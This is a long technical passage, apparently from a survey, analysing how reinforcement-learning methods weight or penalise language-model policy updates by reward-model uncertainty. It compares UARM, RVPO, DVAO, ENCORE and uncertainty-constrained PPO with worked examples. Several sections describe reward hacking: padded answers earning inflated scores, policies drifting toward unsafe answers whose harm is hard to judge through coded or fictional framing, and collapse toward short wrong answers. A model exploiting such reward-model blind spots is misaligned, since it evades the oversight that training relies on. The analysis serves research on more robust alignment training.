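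The last column estimates the signal variance from only the three reliable answers, which gives about 4.1. This reduces the padded answer's weight to 0.04, and the useful answer gets by far the largest advantage. But three answers are very few for estimating a variance, and someone has to decide which answers count as reliable. Averaging $\tau^2$ over many prompts would make it less sensitive to a single inflated score.

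Subtracting the average noise also makes the update unstable. As the padded answer's noise variance rises from 100 to 170, the signal variance falls to 0.9, and the third answer's advantage goes from −1.44 to −3.24, though nothing about that answer has changed. At 174, the average noise exceeds the observed variance, the signal variance drops to $\zeta$, and all four advantages are practically zero. One very uncertain score can therefore stop the policy from learning from three reliable ones. A lower limit on the signal variance, such as a tenth of the observed variance, would prevent both problems.

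### The evidence for UARM

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets of rated answers, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They ranked the test answers by predicted uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the scores on the least uncertain half. For a reward model without uncertainty estimates, they used a random half. The table shows the results.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty | Deep ensemble | Best of 12 other methods | UARM |
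|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM also had the lowest mean absolute error and explained the largest share of the variation in ratings on all three datasets. Its lead over the best alternative was large on PKU-SafeRLHF but only 2% to 5% on the other two, and the results have no error bars.

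These figures do not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Each method trains its own reward model, so a lower error can come from better scores as well as from a better ranking by uncertainty. Comparing UARM's error on its least uncertain half with its error on all its answers would separate the two. The chosen half can also contain answers that are easier to score. On UltraFeedback, the reported figures imply that the ratings in UARM's half vary about 55% as much as those in a random half.

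The tests also provide little evidence about policy training, since the test answers come from the same datasets as the training answers. The June 2026 version of the paper reports no experiment that trains a policy with UARM, although its abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. Its limitations section leaves broader tests of policy training to future work, and no later version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The published results therefore support using the interval width to rank scores by accuracy on answers like those in the training data, but they do not test the weighted advantage.

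## Weighting several reward components separately

Many training recipes score an answer on several components, such as helpfulness and safety, and add up the scores. A reward model can score one component accurately and another poorly on the same answer. For example, its training data may include thousands of clear chemistry explanations but few comparisons that show which explanations are dangerous. A single variance for the total doesn't show which component's score is unreliable.

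### What a single variance leaves out

Suppose an answer scores +2 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, relative to the average for its prompt. True rewards have a variance of 1 on each component. In one case the error variance is 0.25 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and in another case these error variances are swapped.

If the errors are independent, the total has an error variance of 4.25 in both cases, so a single weight would be the same in both and leave the total at 0. Applying the shrinkage formula to each component gives the more reliable score a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2. The total is then +1.2 when helpfulness is the more reliable score and −1.2 when safety is. Lou and colleagues sum URM's attribute variances into one number, which removes this distinction.

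### A weight for each component

With $K$ components, the weighted advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\tilde A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, w_{ik}\, \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{\tau_k}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{\tau_k^2}{\tau_k^2 + \sigma_{ik}^2}.$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the answer's score on component $k$, $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean score on it, $\sigma_{ik}^2$ is the predicted variance and $\tau_k^2$ is the variance of the true rewards. The reliability weight is $w_{ik}$, and $\alpha_k$ is the component's priority, which the developer chooses.

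Dividing by $\tau_k$ puts the components on one scale. Without it, a helpfulness score from 0 to 100 would dominate a safety score from 0 to 1. GDPO, a variant of GRPO for several rewards, instead divides each component by the observed standard deviation of its scores, which includes scoring errors. Applying a reliability weight as well shrinks a noisy component twice. With a signal variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the observed standard deviation is 2.24. Dividing by it and then multiplying by the reliability weight of 0.2 leaves 9% of the original score, compared with 20% when dividing by $\tau_k$.

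As with a single reward, the weight has to be applied after this scaling. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained policies on medical questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. They gave each criterion a priority, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, and multiplied each criterion's raw score by its priority. Standardising each criterion then cancelled the priorities completely.

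Some methods also divide the weights by their sum, which keeps the total update at a steady size but discards the overall level of reliability. Two weights of 0.2 become 0.5 each, and so do two weights of 0.8. The division also makes each component's weight depend on the others. If safety's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while helpfulness stays at 0.8, helpfulness's weight after division rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though its score is no more reliable. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) averages criterion scores in this way but also keeps the mean reliability as a separate number, which a gate could use to scale the whole update. The method's science experiments set every reliability to 1, so they don't test unequal weights.

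Separate weights also assume that errors on different components are unrelated. That is doubtful when all the outputs read the same hidden state, because a long, confident answer may get inflated scores for both helpfulness and accuracy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) allows for this by modelling the errors of several reward heads with a covariance matrix. With such a matrix $S$ for the errors and another, $T$, for the true rewards, the best linear estimate of all the components together is

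$$\hat{\mathbf a} = T\,(T+S)^{-1}\,(\mathbf r - \bar{\mathbf r}).$$

If both matrices are diagonal, this reduces to the separate weights. Suppose two components each have a signal variance and an error variance of 1, and an answer scores +2 on both. With independent errors, each estimate is +1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, each estimate drops to +0.71, because one shared mistake could explain both high scores. If the scores are +2 and −2, the same correlation moves the estimates from ±1 to ±1.67, because a shared mistake would have pushed both scores in the same direction. Estimating $S$ requires answers with known true rewards on every component, so few developers will have enough data for more than a handful of components.

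### Why the weights can vanish

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, use uncertainty to balance several tasks within one network, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. For two regression tasks with squared errors $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$, the network minimises

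$$\frac{\mathcal L_1}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\mathcal L_2}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log \sigma_1 + \log \sigma_2.$$

The network learns one variance for each task during training and uses it for every image. A task with larger errors gets a larger variance, which gives it a smaller weight. As in the loss for a variance head, the logarithms keep the variances from growing without limit. Without them, the network could reduce its loss to zero by ignoring both tasks. Kendall and colleagues note that weights learned from a plain weighted sum quickly converge to zero.

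The method's learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weighting tested and 0.640 for a network trained on depth alone.

Policy training has no equivalent of the logarithm in the multi-task loss. The reward model is frozen, and no loss increases with its predicted variance. Suppose an unsafe answer has a safety score 3 points below average and the signal variance is 1. With a predicted variance of 0.25, the score lowers the answer's advantage by 2.4. The reduction is 0.6 at a predicted variance of 4 and 0.12 at 24. Training therefore favours versions of an unsafe answer whose safety is hard to judge, perhaps because they use coded language or a fictional setting. In the multi-task loss, raising the variance from 0.25 to 24 would add about 2.3 to the logarithm.

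### When a gate overrules a safety warning

The most serious danger arises even if the policy never learns to seek out high variance. Suppose an answer scores +2 for helpfulness with a variance of 0.25, and −3 for safety with a variance of 4. The unweighted sum is −1, so training discourages the answer. With a signal variance of 1 for both components, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted sum is

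$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-3) = +1.$$

Training now encourages the answer. The gate has overruled a safety warning because the warning was uncertain.

If all the assumptions hold, this is the right decision on average. With normally distributed errors and true rewards, the true total has an expected value of +1 and an 84% chance of being positive. But at least three of the assumptions are weak for safety.

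With a signal variance of 1, a true safety score of −3 or lower has a probability of about 1 in 740, so the formula treats most of the low score as error. In practice, most answers are harmless and a few are very harmful, and a normal distribution with a small variance fits that pattern badly. If the signal variance for safety is 9 instead, the weight is 0.69 and the sum is about −0.5. The sum turns negative once the signal variance exceeds about 4.6. A developer who estimated the signal variance from everyday prompts could easily set it too low for dangerous ones.

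Adding the components also assumes that extra helpfulness can make up for harm at a fixed rate. In the example, there is about a 6% chance that the true safety score is −2 or worse. That risk would be acceptable for a politeness score, but probably not for a safety score when the answer explains how to make a poison.

Finally, separate weights ignore any relationship between the true rewards. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, the more helpful answers tend to be less safe. If true helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.5 across the answers, the reliable helpfulness score is evidence that the answer is unsafe, so the matrix formula lowers the safety estimate from −0.6 to −1.17 and the total from +1 to about +0.5.

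Exempting safety from the gate also has a drawback, because safety models flag some harmless answers as harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of harmless answers that such a cost model gave high harm scores, 0.80 and 0.70, and attributes such errors to the model reacting to certain terms regardless of context. At full weight, these errors teach a policy to refuse reasonable requests.

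The table compares several remedies on the example.

| Rule | Helpfulness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliability weights | +2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Reliability weights | +1.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Safety weight of at least 0.6 | +1.6 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Gate that weakens only praise for safety | +1.6 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Referral that returns a safety score of −3 with variance 0.25 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −0.8 |

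A floor on the safety weight is the easiest remedy to add, but it protects only against cases like those used to choose it. Here, helpfulness would still outweigh safety with any floor below 0.53, and a helpfulness score of +3 would outweigh it even with a floor of 0.6.

A one-sided gate weakens favourable safety scores and leaves unfavourable ones at full strength. This biases the policy against answers whose safety scores are uncertain. Suppose many answers are exactly average in safety and their scores have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. The gate shrinks the positive errors to a fifth and leaves the negative ones unchanged, so these answers get an average safety advantage of about −0.64 instead of 0. The policy would learn to avoid any subject on which the safety model is uncertain, including legitimate medical or legal questions.

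A one-sided gate also needs a meaningful boundary between praise and warning. The group mean is a poor boundary because, when all the answers to a prompt are unsafe, the least unsafe one still scores above the mean and appears to deserve praise. *Safe RLHF* offers a better boundary. Its annotators also label individual answers as safe or unsafe, and training uses these labels so that a positive cost indicates an unsafe answer.

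Referral sends the answer to a person or a stronger judge. It is the only one of these remedies that adds information, but each referral takes time or money, so it suits rare cases in which an uncertain safety score determines whether the total reward is positive or negative.

Developers can also treat safety as a constraint instead of adding it to the other reward components. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) maximises the helpfulness reward subject to a limit on harm that must hold with high probability. More uncertainty about harm makes this limit harder to satisfy, whereas in a variance-weighted sum it makes the safety score easier for the other components to outweigh.

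### Rewards that are easy to measure

The same problem affects reward components unrelated to safety. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a policy that earns one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The policy can always produce a short answer, but its attempts at a correct one sometimes fail. The paper proves that any rule treating the two rewards alike eventually favours short answers, even if the policy starts out mostly trying to be correct. In one experiment, a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a wrong eight-token answer to a question about remainders.

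Reliability weights could make this worse. A program can count tokens without error, so the brevity reward would get a weight of 1, while a learned correctness score would get a lower weight. The gate would shift the policy towards whatever is easiest to measure. In the experiments, lowering the weight on the brevity reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. A developer could similarly count helpfulness only for answers that pass a safety check, but would still need a separate rule for uncertain passes, such as referring them for review.

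### Methods that use other variances

Several methods for combining rewards adjust the weights using a variance unrelated to the reward model's error. Some give more influence to the components that a reliability weight would suppress.

RVPO targets answers that do well on one component and badly on another. It standardises the $K$ components, giving scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and combines them with a soft minimum:

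$$A = -\frac{1}{c}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-cZ_k}\right) \approx \bar Z - \frac{c}{2}\,\text{Var}(Z).$$

The variance here is taken across one answer's component scores, and the approximation holds when it is small. The soft minimum is close to the mean when the coefficient $c$ is near zero and close to the lowest score when $c$ is very large. A helpfulness score of +2 and a safety score of −3 have a mean of −0.5, but their soft minimum with $c = 1$ is −2.3. A small change in the safety score then affects the soft minimum about 150 times as much as an equal change in the helpfulness score.

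Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, RVPO's best checkpoints averaged 0.254 over five training runs with a 14-billion-parameter policy, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. The simplest alternative, ordinary GRPO with a single overall score from the judge, reached 0.242, and its gap to RVPO is smaller than the variation between runs. RVPO's advantage was clearer at the end of training, when it averaged 0.217, compared with 0.143 for GRPO and 0.042 for GDPO. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, however, GRPO finished slightly ahead, at 0.160 to 0.152.

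A low score can reflect a bad answer or a bad measurement, and the soft minimum does not distinguish between them. To test this, Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion, so that its scores carried no information. In a 3-billion-parameter model, that criterion's weight rose from 1.01 to 1.19 times an equal share with the soft minimum, and from 0.92 to 2.10 times with a hard minimum. A good reliability weight would have fallen close to zero. The corruption had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, but the flips were independent from answer to answer, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit.

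Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use the spread of each component's scores across the answers to one prompt. They multiply each standardised component by its standard deviation $s_k$ and divide by the total:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k s_k A_{ik}}{\sum_k \alpha_k s_k}, \qquad A_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}.$$

The reasoning is that a component with widely spread scores gives the policy more to learn from, while one with nearly identical scores mostly contributes noise. This makes sense if the scores are accurate, but errors also add to the spread and raise the weight. In the safety example, the expected standard deviations are 1.12 for helpfulness and 2.24 for safety, so safety gets twice the weight even though its scores are less reliable.

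| Method | Quantity that sets the weight | Safety's share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | 50% |
| Reliability weight | Predicted error variance | 20% |
| DVAO | Spread across answers | 67% |
| RVPO with $c=1$ | How low the component's score is | 99% |

DVAO gives the reward components the same relative influence as running GRPO on the weighted sum of the raw rewards. Since $s_k A_{ik}$ equals $r_{ik} - \bar r_k$, DVAO's numerator is that sum minus its mean. Only the denominator differs, which scales all the advantages for a prompt by the same factor relative to GRPO. With two components of equal spread and priority, this factor is 1 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.5 if their correlation is −0.5, so DVAO takes smaller steps on prompts where the components conflict.

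This scaling seems to help. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy and kept 99.9% of its answers within a length limit. Adding the raw rewards instead gave 39.0% and 96.4%. With 8 billion parameters, the gain in accuracy was smaller, from 46.3% to 47.5%. Mathematical accuracy and length are easy to check, so Jiang and colleagues' experiments did not test what happens when a component's spread comes from scoring errors.

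Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, give less weight to safety rules whose ratings are more spread out. They had a language model rate answers on ten rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences. The correlation between entropy and agreement was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. Their method, ENCORE, weights each rule in proportion to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the rule's entropy, with the weights summing to one.

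These weights are the same for every answer, so a usually reliable rule keeps its weight even on an answer where it is unreliable. A rule can also have low entropy without being useful. If it gives every answer the same rating, it has zero entropy and gets the highest weight, although its ratings don't help distinguish better answers from worse ones.

ENCORE and DVAO treat spread differently because the observed variance includes both real differences and errors. A developer can separate the two by subtracting each component's average predicted error variance from its observed variance, as UARM does for a single reward. If DVAO used the remaining signal variance, the two components in the example would get equal weights, and a reliability weight could then reduce the influence of the uncertain safety score.

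Combining a reliability weight with RVPO is harder, because the weight reduces the influence of a low, uncertain score while RVPO increases it. Applying the reliability weights first turns +2 and −3 into +1.6 and −0.6, and the soft minimum of these is almost 0. The answer would then have little effect on the policy, which is a defensible compromise. Montero and colleagues tried applying fixed priority weights before the soft minimum. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best HealthBench score fell from 0.230 to between 0.160 and 0.201.

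### Two robot systems that gate one reward

Two systems that control robots or simulated vehicles apply a confidence gate to one learned reward and leave the other reward components ungated. Neither uses a predicted variance, but their ablations show the effect such a gate can have.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot for making progress through a task. Its model compares a short clip of the robot's behaviour with every clip from one successful demonstration, and the best match indicates how far the robot has got. A gate accepts the match only if its similarity score is within 0.5 of the best score that the matched demonstration clip gets when compared with the demonstration itself. The robot earns a reward of 1 when an accepted match shows more progress than before and 0 otherwise, so the gate can withhold a reward but cannot impose a penalty. In simulation, the robot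 also receives a reward of 5 for completing the task and a penalty of 0.5 per step, and the gate affects neither.

Removing the gate or making it too strict lowered success rates on the two simulated tasks used for the ablation. The researchers also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received half as much progress reward as the successful one with the gate, and about 1.9 times as much without it. This reversal comes from only one pair of attempts.

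On a real robot, the full system folded a shirt in 25 of 30 trials after 90 practice episodes, compared with 9 for another learned progress reward and 7 for a reward given only on success. Yang and colleagues did not include a version without the gate in these trials, so they can't attribute the difference to the gate.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) got much weaker results in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each scene with descriptions of good and bad driving. A good match earned a small bonus, multiplied by a confidence weight. The cost of collisions stayed at full strength.

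The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Both comparisons are with a policy that got no bonus, so they test the bonus and the gate together. The gate was hardly selective in the hardest setting, where its median weight was between 0.90 and 0.98.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the gate's separate effect only in a racing simulation, with three training runs per version. The average collision cost during training was 30.5 with the gate and 40.2 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.30$). No policy completed even the first stage of the track, and the policies with lower collision costs were mostly those that drove less.

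The formula for this gate is also questionable in that it measures the gap between the matches with good and bad descriptions but ignores which match is stronger. A scene that clearly looks like an imminent crash therefore gets a weight near 1, which leaves the bonus for good driving almost unreduced. As a confidence weight, the gate should measure confidence in the score it multiplies.

### What exists for language models

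A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no language-model system that predicts a variance for each reward component and uses it to gate that component's advantage during policy training, though several methods come close.

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each rubric criterion its own weight. They ask the judge several paraphrases of the same question, measure how uncertain its verdicts are, and convert that uncertainty into a weight by conformal calibration. This is the nearest match to weighting each component by its predicted variance, though the uncertainty comes from repeated judgements rather than a variance output. A judge that makes the same mistake on every paraphrase would therefore appear certain.

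*Judging the Judges* (2026) weights two language-model judges by the inverse variance of their ratings. It computes each variance from the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. Both judges rate the answer as a whole, so the weights apply to judges, not to reward components. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains several heads that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, and takes its main reward from the head with the smallest standard deviation. These heads all estimate the same overall reward. If they estimated helpfulness and safety separately, this rule would ignore safety whenever the safety score was less certain.

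Other systems weight components separately but for different reasons. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) predicts how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. It scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four sets of rubrics. *Pragma-VL* (2026) changes the balance between helpfulness and safety according to the user's request. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate advantage for each reward component of a simulated robot and has a language model choose the weighting rule from the robot's recent performance. This improved returns over PPO by about 6.5% on average. Part of this gain came from an extra reward that the language model designed.

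URM, UARM and this robot system together contain all the parts of a per-component gate, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines them. So nobody seems to have measured how often a confident helpfulness score would outweigh an uncertain safety warning in real training.

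## Choosing between weakening an update and penalising uncertainty

When the reward model's predicted variance for an answer is high, a reliability weight shrinks the policy update from that answer, while an uncertainty penalty lowers the answer's score, so the policy learns to avoid it. The two methods can therefore move the policy in opposite directions, even though they use the same variance.

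### What each rule does to an answer

The usual penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the score:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \lambda\sigma^2.$$

Doubling every score quadruples every variance, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to halve to keep the same effect. Some methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation rather than the variance, which gives the lower end of the interval in *RewardUQ*. Using the upper end favours uncertain answers, which can help a developer choose what to label next.

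The padded answer from the case study by Pan and colleagues has a score of 20 and an assumed variance of 100, while the useful answer has a score of 8 and a variance of 1. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance gives penalised scores of $20 - 100\lambda$ and $8 - \lambda$. The padded answer scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 12/99, or about 0.121.

The table gives the advantages for the whole group in points, not divided by the standard deviation. The weight column uses the reliability-weighted mean as its baseline and takes the signal variance from the three reliable answers.

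| Answer | Score | Variance | No correction | Weight | Penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | Penalty, $\lambda=0.2$ | Penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and useful | 8.0 | 1 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +11.4 |
| Second | 5.5 | 1 | −3.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +8.9 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −1.6 | +5.9 |
| Padded | 20.0 | 100 | +11.0 | +0.6 | +3.6 | −3.9 | −26.1 |

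The weight leaves the padded answer with a small positive advantage, whereas a penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ makes it the worst of the four. But raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowers the padded answer's score to −30, which pulls the group mean down to −3.9 and gives even the poor third answer a large positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help much, since the useful answer would then get +0.75 and the poor one would still get +0.39.

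### Ambiguous prompts and unfamiliar answers

Suppose a user asks for a name for a cat. People's tastes differ, so every suggestion has a variance of about 4. A penalty subtracts the same amount from every score, and subtracting the group mean, or any other baseline that adapts to the prompt, cancels it. A weight still reduces the update, so it is the better tool for ambiguity that no answer can avoid. If the variances differ a little, the penalty does have an effect, but probably an unwelcome one, because it favours the answer that divides people least. On a contested question, that answer may be bland or evasive.

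Penalising uncertainty is more useful than weakening the update when some answers are unlike the reward model's training data and others aren't. If the policy finds a format that the reward model overrates, a weight of 0.1 slows the spread of that format but doesn't stop it. Once most answers use the format, all the weights are small, and the reward does little to move the policy away from it. A penalty can move the policy away, but it has to act early, because when every answer to a prompt uses the format, the penalties are about equal and cancel.

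A penalty also discourages good new answers. A correct proof by an unusual method may have a high variance because the reward model's training data contained nothing like it. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pushing the policy away from such a proof. Ono and colleagues show that averaging each advantage over the plausible versions of the reward model's last layer gives the ordinary Dr. GRPO update. A penalty needs a further reason, such as a strong aversion to bad outcomes or evidence that unfamiliar answers tend to be overrated. Reinforcement learning provides some of that evidence, because it favours overrated answers.

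### The penalty as a worst case

Hahami and colleagues derive the penalty from a worst-case objective. Let $p$ be the distribution of rewards that the reward model considers plausible for an answer. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ and pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}.$$

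The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The divergence is then $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]/\beta - \log Z$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and adding the expected reward cancels the terms in $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ and leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = \exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so the effective reward is

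$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. In a related Bayesian derivation without an adversary, the sign flips, so uncertainty raises the reward. The penalty therefore comes from guarding against the worst case rather than from uncertainty itself.

With an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. A very large $\beta$ keeps the adversary from changing these probabilities, so the effective reward is the mean score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward becomes the ensemble minimum. Coste and colleagues (2023) tested three rules on ensembles: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

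Suppose eight of ten members give an answer 10 points and two give it 0. The mean is 8, the minimum is 0 and the sample variance is 17.8.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.91 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.11 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −80.9 |

When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the Gaussian formula gives a reward below every member's score. A normal distribution's tail extends to arbitrarily low rewards, and a small $\beta$ lets the adversary move probability far into it. The exact formula only reweights the scores that the members gave. But all ten members may miss how bad an answer is, so staying within their scores isn't a decisive argument for the exact formula. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

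Hahami and colleagues also propose using the policy's KL coefficient as $\beta$, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. In the example with scores of 20 and 8, the padded answer falls behind once $\beta$ is below about 4.1. But a KL coefficient of 0.05 would give $\lambda = 10$ and a penalised score of −980 for the padded answer. After standardisation, the other three answers would have almost identical advantages, and the policy would learn almost nothing about which is best. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ and the KL coefficient play different roles and need not be equal. In practice, $\lambda$ still needs tuning, and the main text of their paper has no training runs to show which values work.

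### Limiting movement where the variance is high

A third approach leaves the score unchanged and limits how far the policy can move. In a short talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described this as keeping the language model from moving too far in directions where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) developed the idea in a paper of the same name, and Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested it more widely in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*.

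Their model assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a normal error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(y)$, independent of the errors on other answers. If training changes the probability of answer $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to $\pi(y)$, the error in the estimated improvement has variance $\sum_y \sigma^2(y)\,(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2$. The method puts a limit on this quantity:

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\hat R(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \sigma^2(y)\big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

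For small moves, the solution changes each probability in proportion to $(\hat R(y) - c)/\sigma^2(y)$, where $c$ is the mean score weighted by inverse variance. In the group above, the changes are proportional to +2.62 for the useful answer, +0.12 and −2.88 for the next two, and +0.15 for the padded one. The constraint therefore acts like an inverse-variance weight, keeping uncertain answers near their starting probability without pushing the policy away from them.

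The main theorem states that the variance-weighted policy is no more likely than one with an ordinary, unweighted limit on movement to end up worse than the starting policy. In a simulated example with three possible answers, weighting by variance reduced the probability of ending up worse from 39% to 0.15%.

The published proof has a gap, because it doesn't require the probabilities to sum to one. It moves each probability in proportion to $\hat R/\sigma^2$, which would make every answer more likely if all the scores were positive. Subtracting $c$ fixes this, and the theorem's inequality still holds for small moves. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the reward model's errors are independent and zero on average. Neither assumption holds if the reward model overrates a whole style of answer.

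A second theorem is meant to give a lower bound on the true improvement by subtracting $\beta$ times the standard deviation from the estimated improvement. Its exponent is printed inverted, so the stated confidence rises as $\beta$ shrinks. The proof implies that $\beta$ must grow with the square root of the number of possible answers, which is extremely large for text. The theorem can therefore motivate the form of the constraint, but it can't be used to set its strength.

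For language models, Banerjee and colleagues replace the squared differences with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance. PPO then maximises

$$\hat R(y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Doubling an answer's probability incurs a penalty of about $0.69\,\beta\sigma^2$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is 3.5 points at a variance of 100 and 0.03 at a variance of 1. This penalty is zero for every answer at the start of training, however uncertain, whereas an ordinary variance penalty applies from the first step.

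The paper gives the best policy as $\pi_0\exp(\hat R/\beta\sigma^2)$, but this formula changes when someone adds a constant to every score. The exact solution for each prompt is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(y)-c}{\beta\sigma^2(y)} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one and absorbs any such constant. The −1 has a curious effect. If an answer's variance is far larger than the others', its probability drops to about 37% of the starting value, almost regardless of its score. The weighted KL term gives credit for making uncertain answers rarer, so this version contains a mild, bounded penalty after all.

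In 2024, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, estimating the reward variance from ten small reward heads on a shared network. They trained 40 policies with each method, matched how far the policies moved, and scored them with a larger reward model. The starting policy averaged 0.19, ordinary PPO 0.34 and the variance-aware version 0.22, so the variance-aware version lost four-fifths of the improvement. The variance of the scores across policies also fell, from 0.06 to 0.012. But if the results are roughly normal, about 39% of the variance-aware policies would still score below the starting policy, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

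The 2025 results look better. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies per method in each of seven settings and found no significant difference in average reward. The table shows how much the spread shrank and how often a policy scored below the starting policy.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Variance across runs, ordinary ÷ variance-aware | Below start, ordinary PPO | Below start, variance-aware |
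|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten heads | 6.3 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.3 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5 | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 | 29% | 24% |

The paper reports that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant. With 80 policies in each group, however, a standard test gives $p$ of about 0.2 for the three smallest reductions, and only the other four are clearly significant.

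Six of the settings also make the task easy for the method. In these, a language model gives each answer a range of plausible style ratings. Training uses a random score from that range, and the midpoint counts as the true reward. The errors are therefore independent, average zero and have a known variance, as the theorem assumes, so the policy has no consistent mistake to exploit. The Qwen policies also had a learning rate of about $3\times10^{-9}$, thousands of times lower than GPT-2's, so they probably changed very little. Only the GPT-2 setting tests the method against the errors of a trained reward model.

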